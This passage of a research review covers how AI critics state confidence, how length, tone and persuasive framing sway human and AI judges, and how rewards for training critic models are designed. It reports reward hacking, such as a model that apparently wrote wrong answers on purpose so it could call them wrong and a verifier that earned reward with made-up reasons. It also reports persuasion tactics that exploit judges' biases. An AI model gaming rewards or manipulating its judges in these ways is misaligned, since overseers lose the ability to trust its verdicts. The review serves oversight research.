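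Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Llama 3 8B was off by nearly 28, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Stating the number directly avoids this error.

A model may interpret a word as people do and still use it badly. Duan and colleagues fitted a probability to each expression GPT-4o used in answers to science questions, based on how often those answers were right. The value for "very likely" was about 36%. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, since the same fitting gave "likely" a value of zero and gave three different expressions the same 36%, perhaps because there were few examples of each. The broader result is more secure. On a set of school mathematics problems, reading GPT-4o's hedges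 as people would was worse than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

#### Choosing a hedge to match the evidence

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat each hedge as a spread of probabilities that different readers might take from it. To build a list of phrases, they had a model write 20 sentences with each phrase, and three models rated how confident each sentence sounded, three times over. They then fitted a curve to the ratings. Its centre gives the typical reading and its width shows how far readers disagree. In the version that worked best, the procedure for rewording an answer runs as follows:

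1. The model answers the question 20 times, and the share of answers with the most common meaning gives a first estimate of confidence.
2. A formula fitted to questions with known answers corrects the estimate, so that it matches how often such answers are right.
3. The system finds the five phrases on the list whose spreads are closest to the corrected estimate.
4. Another model rewrites the answer with those phrases as a guide.

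Calibration error, measured from the rewritten text, fell by between 45% and 59% on three sets of questions. Simply asking the models to hedge when unsure reduced it much less. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, that instruction reduced GPT-OSS-20B's error from 0.39 to 0.38, while the full procedure reduced it to 0.18.

Estimates by the readers, the same three language models that had rated the phrases, also followed the intended confidence closely, with a rank correlation above 0.9. The models' ratings had agreed fairly well with people's on a separate set of sentences (a correlation of about 0.85), but Yeh and colleagues did not test whether people recover the intended probability from the rewritten answers. The rewritten answers' discrimination also remained weak, at 0.59 to 0.66 on the scale where 0.5 is chance.

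A critic could use the same procedure by reviewing an answer several times and counting how often it reports the same flaw. Agreement can mislead, though. The 80 or more agents that endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL were unanimous, so the procedure would have started by estimating that the flaw was almost certainly real.

### How people act on stated confidence

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou tested how wording affects people's willingness to rely on an answer. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 bilingual speakers and gave each person 30 difficult geography questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

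Readers relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. That isn't excessive in itself, since GPT-4o was right 89% of the time when it used strong wording in English on a separate set of exam questions. But readers can't tell from the wording which model wrote an answer, and Llama 3.1 8B was wrong in 70% of its strongly worded Japanese answers. Rathi and colleagues multiply the reliance rate by the error rate to estimate how often a reader would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong, and get 12% for GPT-4o in Japanese and 55% for the Llama model. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally, and the two rates come from different sets of questions.

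People relied even more on plain statements than on strongly worded ones, so a critique that doesn't state its confidence may come across as very sure. Participants were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, so a critic can't translate its hedges word for word and expect the same effect.

#### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, examined what happens when an AI hedges on the wrong occasions. They used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person told an AI which pieces to place but could not see its board. A group of 210 people read the exchanges from that person's point of view and chose whether to accept each move or intervene. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one version of its messages:

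| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

Describing the piece helped even without a hedge, because readers could compare the description with the instruction. Well-placed hedges helped further and lost few right moves. But the researchers used the correct solutions to decide where to put them, and a deployed model would not have those solutions.

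When the AI's own uncertainty decided the placement, 29 of the 42 hedged moves (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, a hedge was almost no help in identifying the wrong ones. Readers still responded to the hedges. They accepted right moves that had a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. They accepted wrong moves that lacked a hedge 62% of the time, compared with 56% when those moves were shown in the descriptions-only condition, perhaps because a message without a hedge now seemed more certain. Poelitz and colleagues report these breakdowns descriptively, and the overall difference from descriptions alone was not statistically significant. It is clearer that these hedges helped readers much less than the well-placed ones.

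Across a larger set of moves, GPT-4.1's average confidence was close to its accuracy: it gave its chosen piece a probability of 55% and was right 53% of the time. But on the moves in the study, its uncertainty distinguished right choices from wrong ones no better than chance. In a related test, adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' uncertainty, because they often settled confidently on the wrong piece. A critic could likewise be confident when it has mistaken one function for another.

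The puzzle messages were about an AI's own moves, and a misplaced hedge in a critique could do a different kind of harm. Doubting a right move in the puzzle mostly led to an unnecessary check, but a judge who doubts a real flaw because the critic hedged may approve the faulty answer. If the critic also states a false alarm without a hedge, the judge has reason to give it more weight than the real flaw.

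#### Numbers and reasons

When a judge can follow a critic's reasoning, the critic should probably give that reasoning as well as a probability. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's puzzle answers, 60% of which were right, along with different kinds of support. On visual puzzles, people did about equally well with the answer alone, an explanation or the AI's probabilities. On logic questions from a law school admission test, those who saw explanations got 73% right, compared with 47% for those who saw probabilities and 49% for those who saw only the answer. Each group had just 20 people, and even with explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

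### One flaw in three versions

Suppose a program sorts a company's invoices by date and reports the latest one. It stores the dates as text. If the invoice file writes the day first, the program will put 3 November, written 03/11/2025, before 21 February, written 21/02/2025. If the file writes the year first, the program works. The critic can't see the file, but it notices that another part of the program prints dates with the day first. It could write:

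- Emphatic: "The sorting logic is fundamentally broken. This catastrophic error will unquestionably corrupt every report the company produces."
- Concrete: "Line 12 sorts the dates as text. If the file writes the day first, 03/11/2025 will come before 21/02/2025. This is about 70% likely, because line 30 prints dates that way, but the file isn't available here. If so, the program will report the wrong invoice as the latest. Looking at one date in the file will settle it."
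- Over-hedged: "It might possibly be worth considering whether the handling of dates could, in some circumstances, be less than ideal, although it may well be fine."

The emphatic version gives the judge a verdict to accept or reject. It points to the sorting without explaining the fault, and it leaves out that the program's correctness depends on a file the critic hasn't seen. A judge who trusts it will reject a program that has a 30% chance of being correct.

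With the concrete version, the judge can open the file instead of relying on the critic. A judge without the file can still weigh the two possible mistakes. If the critic is 70% sure the program is faulty, the judge should reject the program if 0.7 times the harm of approving a faulty program is greater than 0.3 times the harm of rejecting a sound one. Separate statements of confidence and severity are useful because the judge needs both for this comparison.

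The over-hedged version is hard to act on or score. "Might possibly" could mean 5% or 50%, and "less than ideal" could describe almost any program, so the critic can claim to have been right whatever the file contains.

### When hedging hides a real flaw

One reasonable argument for hedging less is that a judge with many comments to read may skip the uncertain ones, some of which will identify real errors. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, people were far less likely to accept a correct move when it carried a misplaced hedge. If a critic's hedges have the same effect, a critic that is honest about its doubts could lose to a proposer that states its answer plainly, and the judge would approve more faulty work than if the critic had sounded sure.

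This is a good argument against vague hedges and against hedging everything, but it is weaker against a single probability attached to a specific claim. A critic can open with a grave flaw and describe its consequences plainly while still calling it 20% likely. It can also state the certain parts without qualification. In the invoice example, line 12 certainly sorts dates as text, and only the format of the file is uncertain. If the critic limits its doubt to the format, the judge knows what to check. Putting "perhaps" in front of the whole comment would also cast doubt on the sorting, which anyone can confirm by reading the line.

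## How tone and emphasis sway human and AI judges

A critic can question the right part of an answer and still fail to persuade the judge because the other side writes more or sounds more confident. Experiments on people and AI models show that presentation can change verdicts, but they don't establish how much of the effect comes from tone.

### Debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on detective stories, which have a known culprit but leave room to argue about the clues. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both presented facts from the story, which the judge had not read, then argued their case and replied to each other. The researchers told the models not to invent evidence.

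The researchers then rewrote one side's part to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They varied whether they rewrote the side accusing the culprit or the side accusing the innocent suspect, so they could separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of arguing for the truth. They produced 68 debates from four stories, including one unaltered debate per story. Each of 369 people judged one debate and got a bonus if they named the culprit.

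| Strategy | Weakness it exploits | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Taking a longer argument for a better one | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Leaning on whatever information comes first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Taking technical language for expertise | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Overlooking flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

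On average, the four strategies moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching a strategy from one debater to the other had twice that effect, changing about 17 verdicts in 100. The experiment was too small to establish an effect for any single strategy, and the four estimates are too close together to rank.

Several design choices affect what the result means for critics. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate before people saw it, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come only from rewrites that had already swayed an AI judge. The longer version also contained an extra supporting reason, so its effect may not come from length alone. Most importantly, the researchers left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent never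 had the chance to point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, and debate relies on that kind of correction. The models were also told to use these strategies, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would learn them in training, as some critics have learned to use bold type and capitals.

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% (88 people) correctly named the biased side, and 11% identified the kind of bias. Those 88 had chosen the biased side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. Noticing the bias may help people resist it, but people who already distrusted one side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

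Speaking order also seemed to matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If speaking first really helps, critics are at a disadvantage, because they normally speak after the proposer. But each story kept the same order throughout, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

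Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues note that this doesn't prove directing judges to physical evidence would make them more accurate. The result is consistent with the view that critiques should name something the judge can check.

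### Judges who have already seen the answer

In the detective debates, judges had not heard either side beforehand. A critic's judge has usually read the proposer's answer first and may already believe it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people in that position try to check an answer. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants stated how likely each answer was, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

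On average, doing research made participants more confident in the model's wrong answers, when it should have made them less confident. Their confidence in its right answers rose more. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. That is good evidence only if their search would probably have turned up a contradiction if the answer were wrong, and 20 minutes of reading about surgery may not be enough for someone without medical training. After their research, participants answered about 74% of the questions correctly, roughly what they would have scored by accepting every answer without checking.

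Half of the participants also received a list of six questions, written by the same model, to guide their research. The lists did not improve accuracy, and among the first wave of participants accuracy was slightly lower with them. Experts examined the lists for the 12 questions the model had answered wrongly and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A critic that raises several weak doubts could do similar harm if the judge checks them, finds nothing wrong and then trusts the answer more.

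Deference can also look like successful oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, accuracy was highest when participants did not consult the chatbot, and it fell as conversations grew longer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This raises the combined score without anyone catching an error in the chatbot's reasoning, and it stops helping once the chatbot is more accurate than the person on every topic. They add that confirmation bias may be weaker when the judges are experts or have stronger help, such as a debate over several turns.

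### Persuasion by volume

Larger experiments on political persuasion help separate the effect of emphatic wording from the effect of how much a speaker says. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. They measured how much each conversation changed a person's agreement on a 100-point scale, then had an AI system check 466,769 factual claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

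The checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- The researchers trained a reward model to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to change the person's mind. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.
- When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction was the most persuasive of the eight they tried.
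- In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

The total number of claims a model made predicted how well it persuaded people. The false claims probably did not help. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that tries to supply as many supporting facts as possible starts to run out of true ones.

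The same pattern appeared when AI competed with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and earned more for persuading better, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

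Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Emphatic wording did not explain the AI's persuasive advantage. The models used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than people did, and adjusting for both left the advantage intact.

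These conversations were about political opinions, which have no answer key, and nobody argued the other side, so the results are only indirect evidence about a judge deciding whether a program is correct. They do suggest that a critic could win by listing ten objections when only one is worth making, and that removing the adjectives from its critique would leave most of its influence intact. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help little in training, where the reward depends on the judge's immediate verdict.

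### Length and assertive wording with AI judges

Researchers can test AI judges on many rewordings of the same content. In *Faithful or Fabricated*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare pairs of summaries. In most of their tests, both summaries were paraphrases by a single model, so neither deserved to win. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more assertive tone. They measured how many verdicts moved towards the altered summary and how often the judge's explanation echoed the change, for example by treating padding as useful detail.

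Each judge worked in three ways. It could give a verdict followed by a short explanation, or consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third method, which the researchers call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on those four criteria and supported each with a quotation. It could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base its scores on them alone. The ranges below cover the five judges:

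| Method | Verdicts moved by padding (points) | Verdicts moved by assertive tone (points) | Explanations echoing padding | Explanations echoing tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then explanation | 4–11 | 4–11 | 30–55% | 48–67% |
| Criteria, then verdict | 9–14 | 8–14 | 48–70% | 50–70% |
| Quoted evidence, then scores | 0–2 | 0–2 | 15–26% | 18–26% |

Considering the criteria made the judges easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues think an assertive tone earned extra credit under criteria such as fluency. The judges' explanations would also mislead a person auditing the verdict, who would read that a summary was more detailed or precise and see no sign that padding or tone had influenced the choice.

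Requiring evidence first almost removed the shift in verdicts. Without labels or other cues, it also led judges to call 82–94% of near-identical pairs a tie, while judges who went straight to a verdict almost never did. The method may offer less protection when a judge has to accept or reject an answer and can't declare a tie. But ties don't explain the whole improvement, because judges who considered the criteria also declared many ties and were still easy to sway. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and judges this small may be easier to influence than the models a developer would choose.

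In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) set up a more lopsided contest. One copy of a model explained a true answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral language, and a second copy defended a false answer forcefully, with no sign of doubt. Neither could reply to the other. A third copy then chose between them. The researchers repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

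They wanted a measure that treated a confident mistake as worse than a hesitant one. Their confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, or CW-POR, is

(sum of the judge's confidence in its wrong verdicts) / (sum of its confidence in all its verdicts).

The confidence figure is the judge's own rating multiplied by a measure of how strongly the model internally favours one answer over the other. Suppose a judge picks the false answer on three questions out of ten. If its confidence is 0.9 on those three and 0.5 on the other seven, the CW-POR is 2.7 / 6.2, or about 44%. If the two confidence levels are swapped, it is 1.5 / 7.8, or about 19%. An ordinary error rate would be 30% in both cases.

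For most of the models, the CW-POR was lowest when each side could write up to about 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers contain too little detail to judge, while longer ones leave more room for rhetoric. Above that length, the results differed between models, so the range is a poor guide to how long a critique should be.

The experiment can't show how much of the error came from emphasis, because the false answer was always emphatic and the true one always neutral. A judge that already held one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA might have chosen the false answer even if its defender had used a neutral tone. Separating the effect of emphasis from that of prior misconceptions would require a comparison with false answers presented neutrally.

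### Plain explanations can mislead too

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, made a comparison of this kind with 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans and charts. The researchers kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation that came with it. For the deliberately persuasive version, they used 41 techniques. The average results were:

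| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 points, and a persuasive argument lowered it by 12.5. Three AI raters also scored how rhetorical each explanation was, from 1 to 5. Across the 41 techniques, these scores did not correlate with how far the explanations misled the judges. The most rhetorical technique lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points and the least rhetorical by 14.4.

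The average scores for the techniques ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0, so the experiment provides little evidence about language at the far end of the scale. Its results are also compatible with those of Liu and colleagues and of Tapwal and colleagues, who always gave the judge a reasonable case for both sides and changed how one was presented. Cai and colleagues mostly compared a case for an answer with no case at all. A plausible explanation may account for most of the persuasion, with tone mattering mainly when the content leaves the judge undecided.

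Judges did pay attention to what the explanations said. Text that could have accompanied any answer made them slightly more likely to reject the answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it. Reasons that fitted the answer swayed them even when those reasons did not match the image.

#### A lower bar for every answer

Explanations made judges more willing to accept right answers as well as wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this kind of change from a change in the ability to tell right from wrong. If W is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, R is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, then

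discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

criterion = ½ [z(W) + z(R)].

A lower criterion means that the judge accepts more answers, both correct and incorrect. When calculated from the averages in the table, the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain justification, while discrimination hardly changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures separately for each judge and found the same pattern on average.

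A change like this can have little effect on overall accuracy. In the experiment, accuracy fell by less than two points because about half the answers were wrong, so the gains on one group nearly cancelled the losses on the other. With the same rejection rates, a plain justification would raise accuracy from about 70% to 76% if a fifth of the answers were wrong, but lower it from about 49% to 41% if four fifths were. A developer who tested the judge on mostly correct answers could therefore conclude that explanations were helping.

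Cai and colleagues studied explanations in favour of an answer. A plausible critique might similarly make the judge more likely to reject good and bad answers alike, but that would need to be tested separately.

#### Stronger judges and better instructions

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted persuasion and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna lost this advantage on a second set of questions. Explanations affected the open models more than the proprietary ones. Judges could be swayed even when they knew the answer. On a set of easy questions, they gave the right answer themselves 93% of the time, yet persuasive arguments still reduced their rejection of planted wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

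Pointing at something real could also mislead judges. On questions about objects in a picture, judges rejected 73% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain explanation. When the researchers drew a red box around the object the answer named, the figure fell to 50.3%. The object was in the picture but was not the right answer. A critic that quotes a real line of code but misdescribes what it does gives its judge the same false support.

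Instructions helped somewhat. Telling ten judges that saw persuasive arguments to decide conservatively increased the number of wrong answers they rejected by 25%, and having them answer the question before judging increased it by 13%. The conservative instruction added 22.7 percentage points for one Gemma model but subtracted one point for an InternVL model, so developers would need to test the instructions on the judge they plan to use.

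## Training a critic: what gets rewarded

Instructions can make a judge more careful, but a critic's training shapes the critiques the judge reads. In reinforcement learning, the critic typically writes several critiques of the same answer and receives a reward for each. Training then makes the critic more likely to write critiques like those that received higher rewards.

Developers mostly choose among three kinds of reward. Suppose a critic comments that a program for averaging a list of numbers fails when the list is empty. Developers could have a rater score that comment. They could instead reward the critic for correctly calling the program faulty, whatever reason it gave. Or they could wait for the model that wrote the program to revise it, and reward the critic if the new version works.

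### Ratings of the critique itself

Rewarding a critic for high ratings pushes it to write critiques that look specific, thorough and helpful to the rater. CriticGPT learned from human ratings. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested ratings from an AI judge instead. The judge scored each critique for specificity, actionability, priority, faithfulness, coverage and constructiveness, and the reward was the average of the six scores.

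A highly rated critique may still be of little help to the proposer. In a case Kim and colleagues chose as an illustration, a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion each critiqued a story about martial arts. The smaller critic suggested a few separate changes, such as adding a rival, and the proposer made most of them. The larger critic suggested redesigning the symbolism, motives, climax and ending together, and the proposer adopted only isolated pieces. The larger critic's critique was rated higher (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but the proposer followed it much less closely (3.50 against 8.75). Across 1,000 writing tasks, larger critics consistently got higher ratings, but the revisions improved only slightly more than with smaller critics.

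This matters less when the critic advises a judge, who can act on an objection that the proposer couldn't fix. The greater danger there is a false objection that the rater doesn't recognise as false. *ConsistRM* (2026) gives a small bonus to critiques that closely resemble the model's other critiques of the same input, but a critic can repeat a mistake, as the agents that agreed on a nonexistent OpenSSL flaw did. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to check a model's critique point by point, marking each expected point as matched, missing or contradicted. This catches a critic that approves a calculation the human found wrong, but an invented flaw that contradicts none of the expected points would go unmarked.

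### A correct verdict

When an answer key exists, a developer can reward the critic for correctly judging whether an answer is right. This pushes the critic to commit to a verdict, but the critic can still earn full reward with made-up reasons, as the proof verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* could. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, point out that a model rarely reaches the right answer to a maths problem through faulty steps, whereas a critic that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time.

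Ordinary training samples several answers to each question. Yang and colleagues add a "second-order rollout", in which the same model writes several critiques of an answer, and they train it on both tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy on five sets of maths problems to 59.3%, compared with 56.7% after training on answers alone. The model's verdicts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% after training on critiques alone. The combined method learns more slowly and needs more computation.

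#### How the reward sets the threshold

In the main experiment, the critic earned 0.7 for either kind of right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. Yang and colleagues also tried paying 0.6 for rightly calling an answer correct and 0.8 for rightly calling it wrong. If the critic believes that an answer has probability w of being wrong, it expects 0.8w from calling it wrong and 0.6(1 − w) from calling it correct. Calling it wrong pays better when

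w > 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 43%.

A critic that maximises its reward will therefore reject an answer that it considers 45% likely to be wrong, even though it thinks the answer is probably right. Swapping the two rewards moves the threshold to about 57%. A developer can use the same formula to set rewards according to the harm each mistake would do. If approving a wrong answer is nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 put the threshold at 10%.

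Yang and colleagues report that the 0.6/0.8 version had higher precision and lower recall than the version with equal rewards. The paper doesn't say which class it counts as positive, but the result makes sense if that class is "correct". The 0.6/0.8 critic rejects more answers, so a larger share of the answers it approves are right, but it also approves fewer of the right answers. If flawed answers were the positive class, rejecting more answers would normally raise recall and lower precision.

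#### Unbalanced examples and easy shortcuts

A critic can earn a high reward without examining the answers if most of the training answers are wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, only about 10% of the model's answers were right early in training, and about 45% later. The researchers therefore kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, and discarded questions where the answers were all right or all wrong. Removing this filter lowered average verdict accuracy from 78.6% to 74.9%.

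*Critique to Verify* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a verifier trained on unbalanced data soon tended to call every solution false. Training it on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that criticises its own reasoning didn't settle on a single verdict, and marked 21% of its final answers as wrong.

A critic trained on a balanced set of examples, in which half the answers are wrong, may raise too many false alarms when most of the answers users bring it are correct.

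Yang and colleagues found another shortcut when they rewarded a model only for its critiques of answers it had just written. The model appeared to write wrong answers on purpose, which is easy, and then call them all wrong. Answers prepared in advance worked much better for critique-only training, but fresh answers worked better when the model was also rewarded for answering correctly.

### Improvement in the revised answer

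Rewarding the revision pushes a critic to give advice that the proposer can use. The details of the reward also affect how often it asks for changes. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three versions on school maths problems, using a proposer that did not change during the critic's training:

| Reward | Wrong answer fixed | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled | Wrong answer still wrong |
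|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Extra weight on corrections | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards produced critics that were too conservative. As training went on, their critiques turned fewer right answers wrong, but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. The third reward produced a critic that was too aggressive. It helped fix more wrong answers but kept turning right ones wrong.

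The difference between the first two rewards depends only on whether the original answer was right, which the critique can't change, so both rank critiques of the same answer in the same order. The third could make a critic more aggressive. Suppose the proposer fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 40% of right ones when the critic urges a change, and otherwise keeps its answer. Under the first two rewards, urging a change raises the expected reward only if the answer is more than 67% likely to be wrong. Under the third, the threshold drops to about 29%, because the reward for a right answer that stays right is only 0.2.

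Xi and colleagues found a problem with all three. As training continued, the critics became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. The researchers suggest that this happened because the rewards depended on the proposer's answers and never directly on the critic's verdict. Their own method, Critique-RL, therefore trains the critic in two stages:

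1. The critic judges each step and the final answer, and earns 1 if its verdict on the final answer is right.
2. The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is right, plus a smaller reward if its verdict on the original was right. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the critic that the first stage produced.

The paper gives the weight of the verdict reward in the second stage as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to find out which is right.

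On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results with Qwen2.5-7B as both proposer and critic were:

| Critic | Final answers correct | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained on example critiques only | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the revision | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Critique-RL raised average accuracy on three sets of maths problems by 9.0 points compared with using no critic and by 3.9 points compared with CTRL. On two sets of problems unlike those in training, the gain over no critic was 5.7 points. In a smaller model, leaving out the first of the two stages lowered final accuracy on MATH by one point, and leaving out the second lowered it by 2.7 points.

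The verdicts were much worse on TheoremQA, a harder set of questions that require applying theorems from several subjects. A 72-billion-parameter proposer got 21.4% of these right. Two critics trained only on revisions gave the right verdict 21.4% and 21.1% of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every answer correct. Critique-RL did better, at 46.6%, but a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored almost 79%.

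#### Rewarding the last improvements

A proposer's mistakes become subtler as it improves. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, argue that a critic whose own training has stopped will give less and less useful advice, so they train the two models together. They also give the critic a larger reward for improving work that is already good. If s is the score before revision and t the score after it, both out of 1, the critic earns

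ln[(1 − s + η) / (1 − t + η)],

where η is a constant that keeps the formula finite at a perfect score. If η is very small, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about twelve times as much as one from 0.10 to 0.15. The formula also penalises a critique that makes good work worse. With Qwen3-4B, the average score on four tests of AI agents rose to 77.9, compared with 70.6 after standard reinforcement learning. That comparison measures the whole method, so it can't show how much the formula contributed.

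*RLAC* (2025) provides similar evidence from code. When the critic stayed fixed, its test cases became minor variations on earlier ones, and the proposer could avoid them by simplifying its output without fixing the bugs. The proposer's success rate levelled off at 92.1%, compared with 93.3% when the critic kept learning. A separate validator also tests each failure the critic predicts, so the critic can't succeed with a persuasive description alone.

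### Scoring the critique and revision together

A better revision doesn't prove that the critique was good, because the proposer might have improved its answer anyway or ignored the critique. Yang and colleagues added a reward for the revision to their reward for the verdict. The combination improved both answers and verdicts, but the formula also rewards some false alarms. A critic that rejects a correct answer still gets 0.7 if the proposer's next answer is correct, only 0.1 less than if it had approved the answer.

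Creative writing and research reports have no answer key, so Kim and colleagues used an AI judge for all their rewards. They compared the rating-based reward described earlier with two others. For the outcome-gain reward, the judge compared the original and revised texts without access to the critique. For the joint reward, called TAIScore, the judge received the instruction, both texts and the critique, and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The score reflected whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the proposer acted on it, whether that part of the text improved, and whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the instruction.

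The researchers tested the critics on WritingBench, where the proposer's original texts averaged 72.33 out of 100. They measured the immediate effect of each critic's advice, and then used revisions based on that advice to train the proposer:

| Advice given to the proposer | Immediate gain from revision | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 | – |
| TAIScore critique of a different text | 0.55 | – |
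| Much larger critic without this training | 1.49 | 75.41 |
| Critic trained on critique ratings | 1.90 | 75.18 |
| Critic trained on outcome gain | 2.11 | 75.63 |
| Critic trained on TAIScore | 2.78 | 75.96 |

The proposer gained about a point just by trying again. A critique of the wrong text was less useful than no critique, so the TAIScore critic's advantage came from advice that fitted the text. After training, the TAIScore critic's lead over the outcome-gain critic was only 0.33 points. Kim and colleagues repeated the tests on the same trained models, so we don't know how much the results would change if they repeated the training. Continuing to train the critic as the proposer improved raised the score further, to 76.72.

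In majority votes on 50 writing tasks, volunteers also preferred the proposer trained with the TAIScore critic to the one trained with the larger critic, by 35 to 7. They did not compare the three rewards with one another.

The joint reward suits a critic that helps a proposer revise. It could be a poor choice for a critic that advises a judge, because it gives less reward for reporting a real flaw that the proposer can't fix. The critic might learn to leave out the flaws that should lead the judge to reject the answer.

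### Weak critics and stronger proposers

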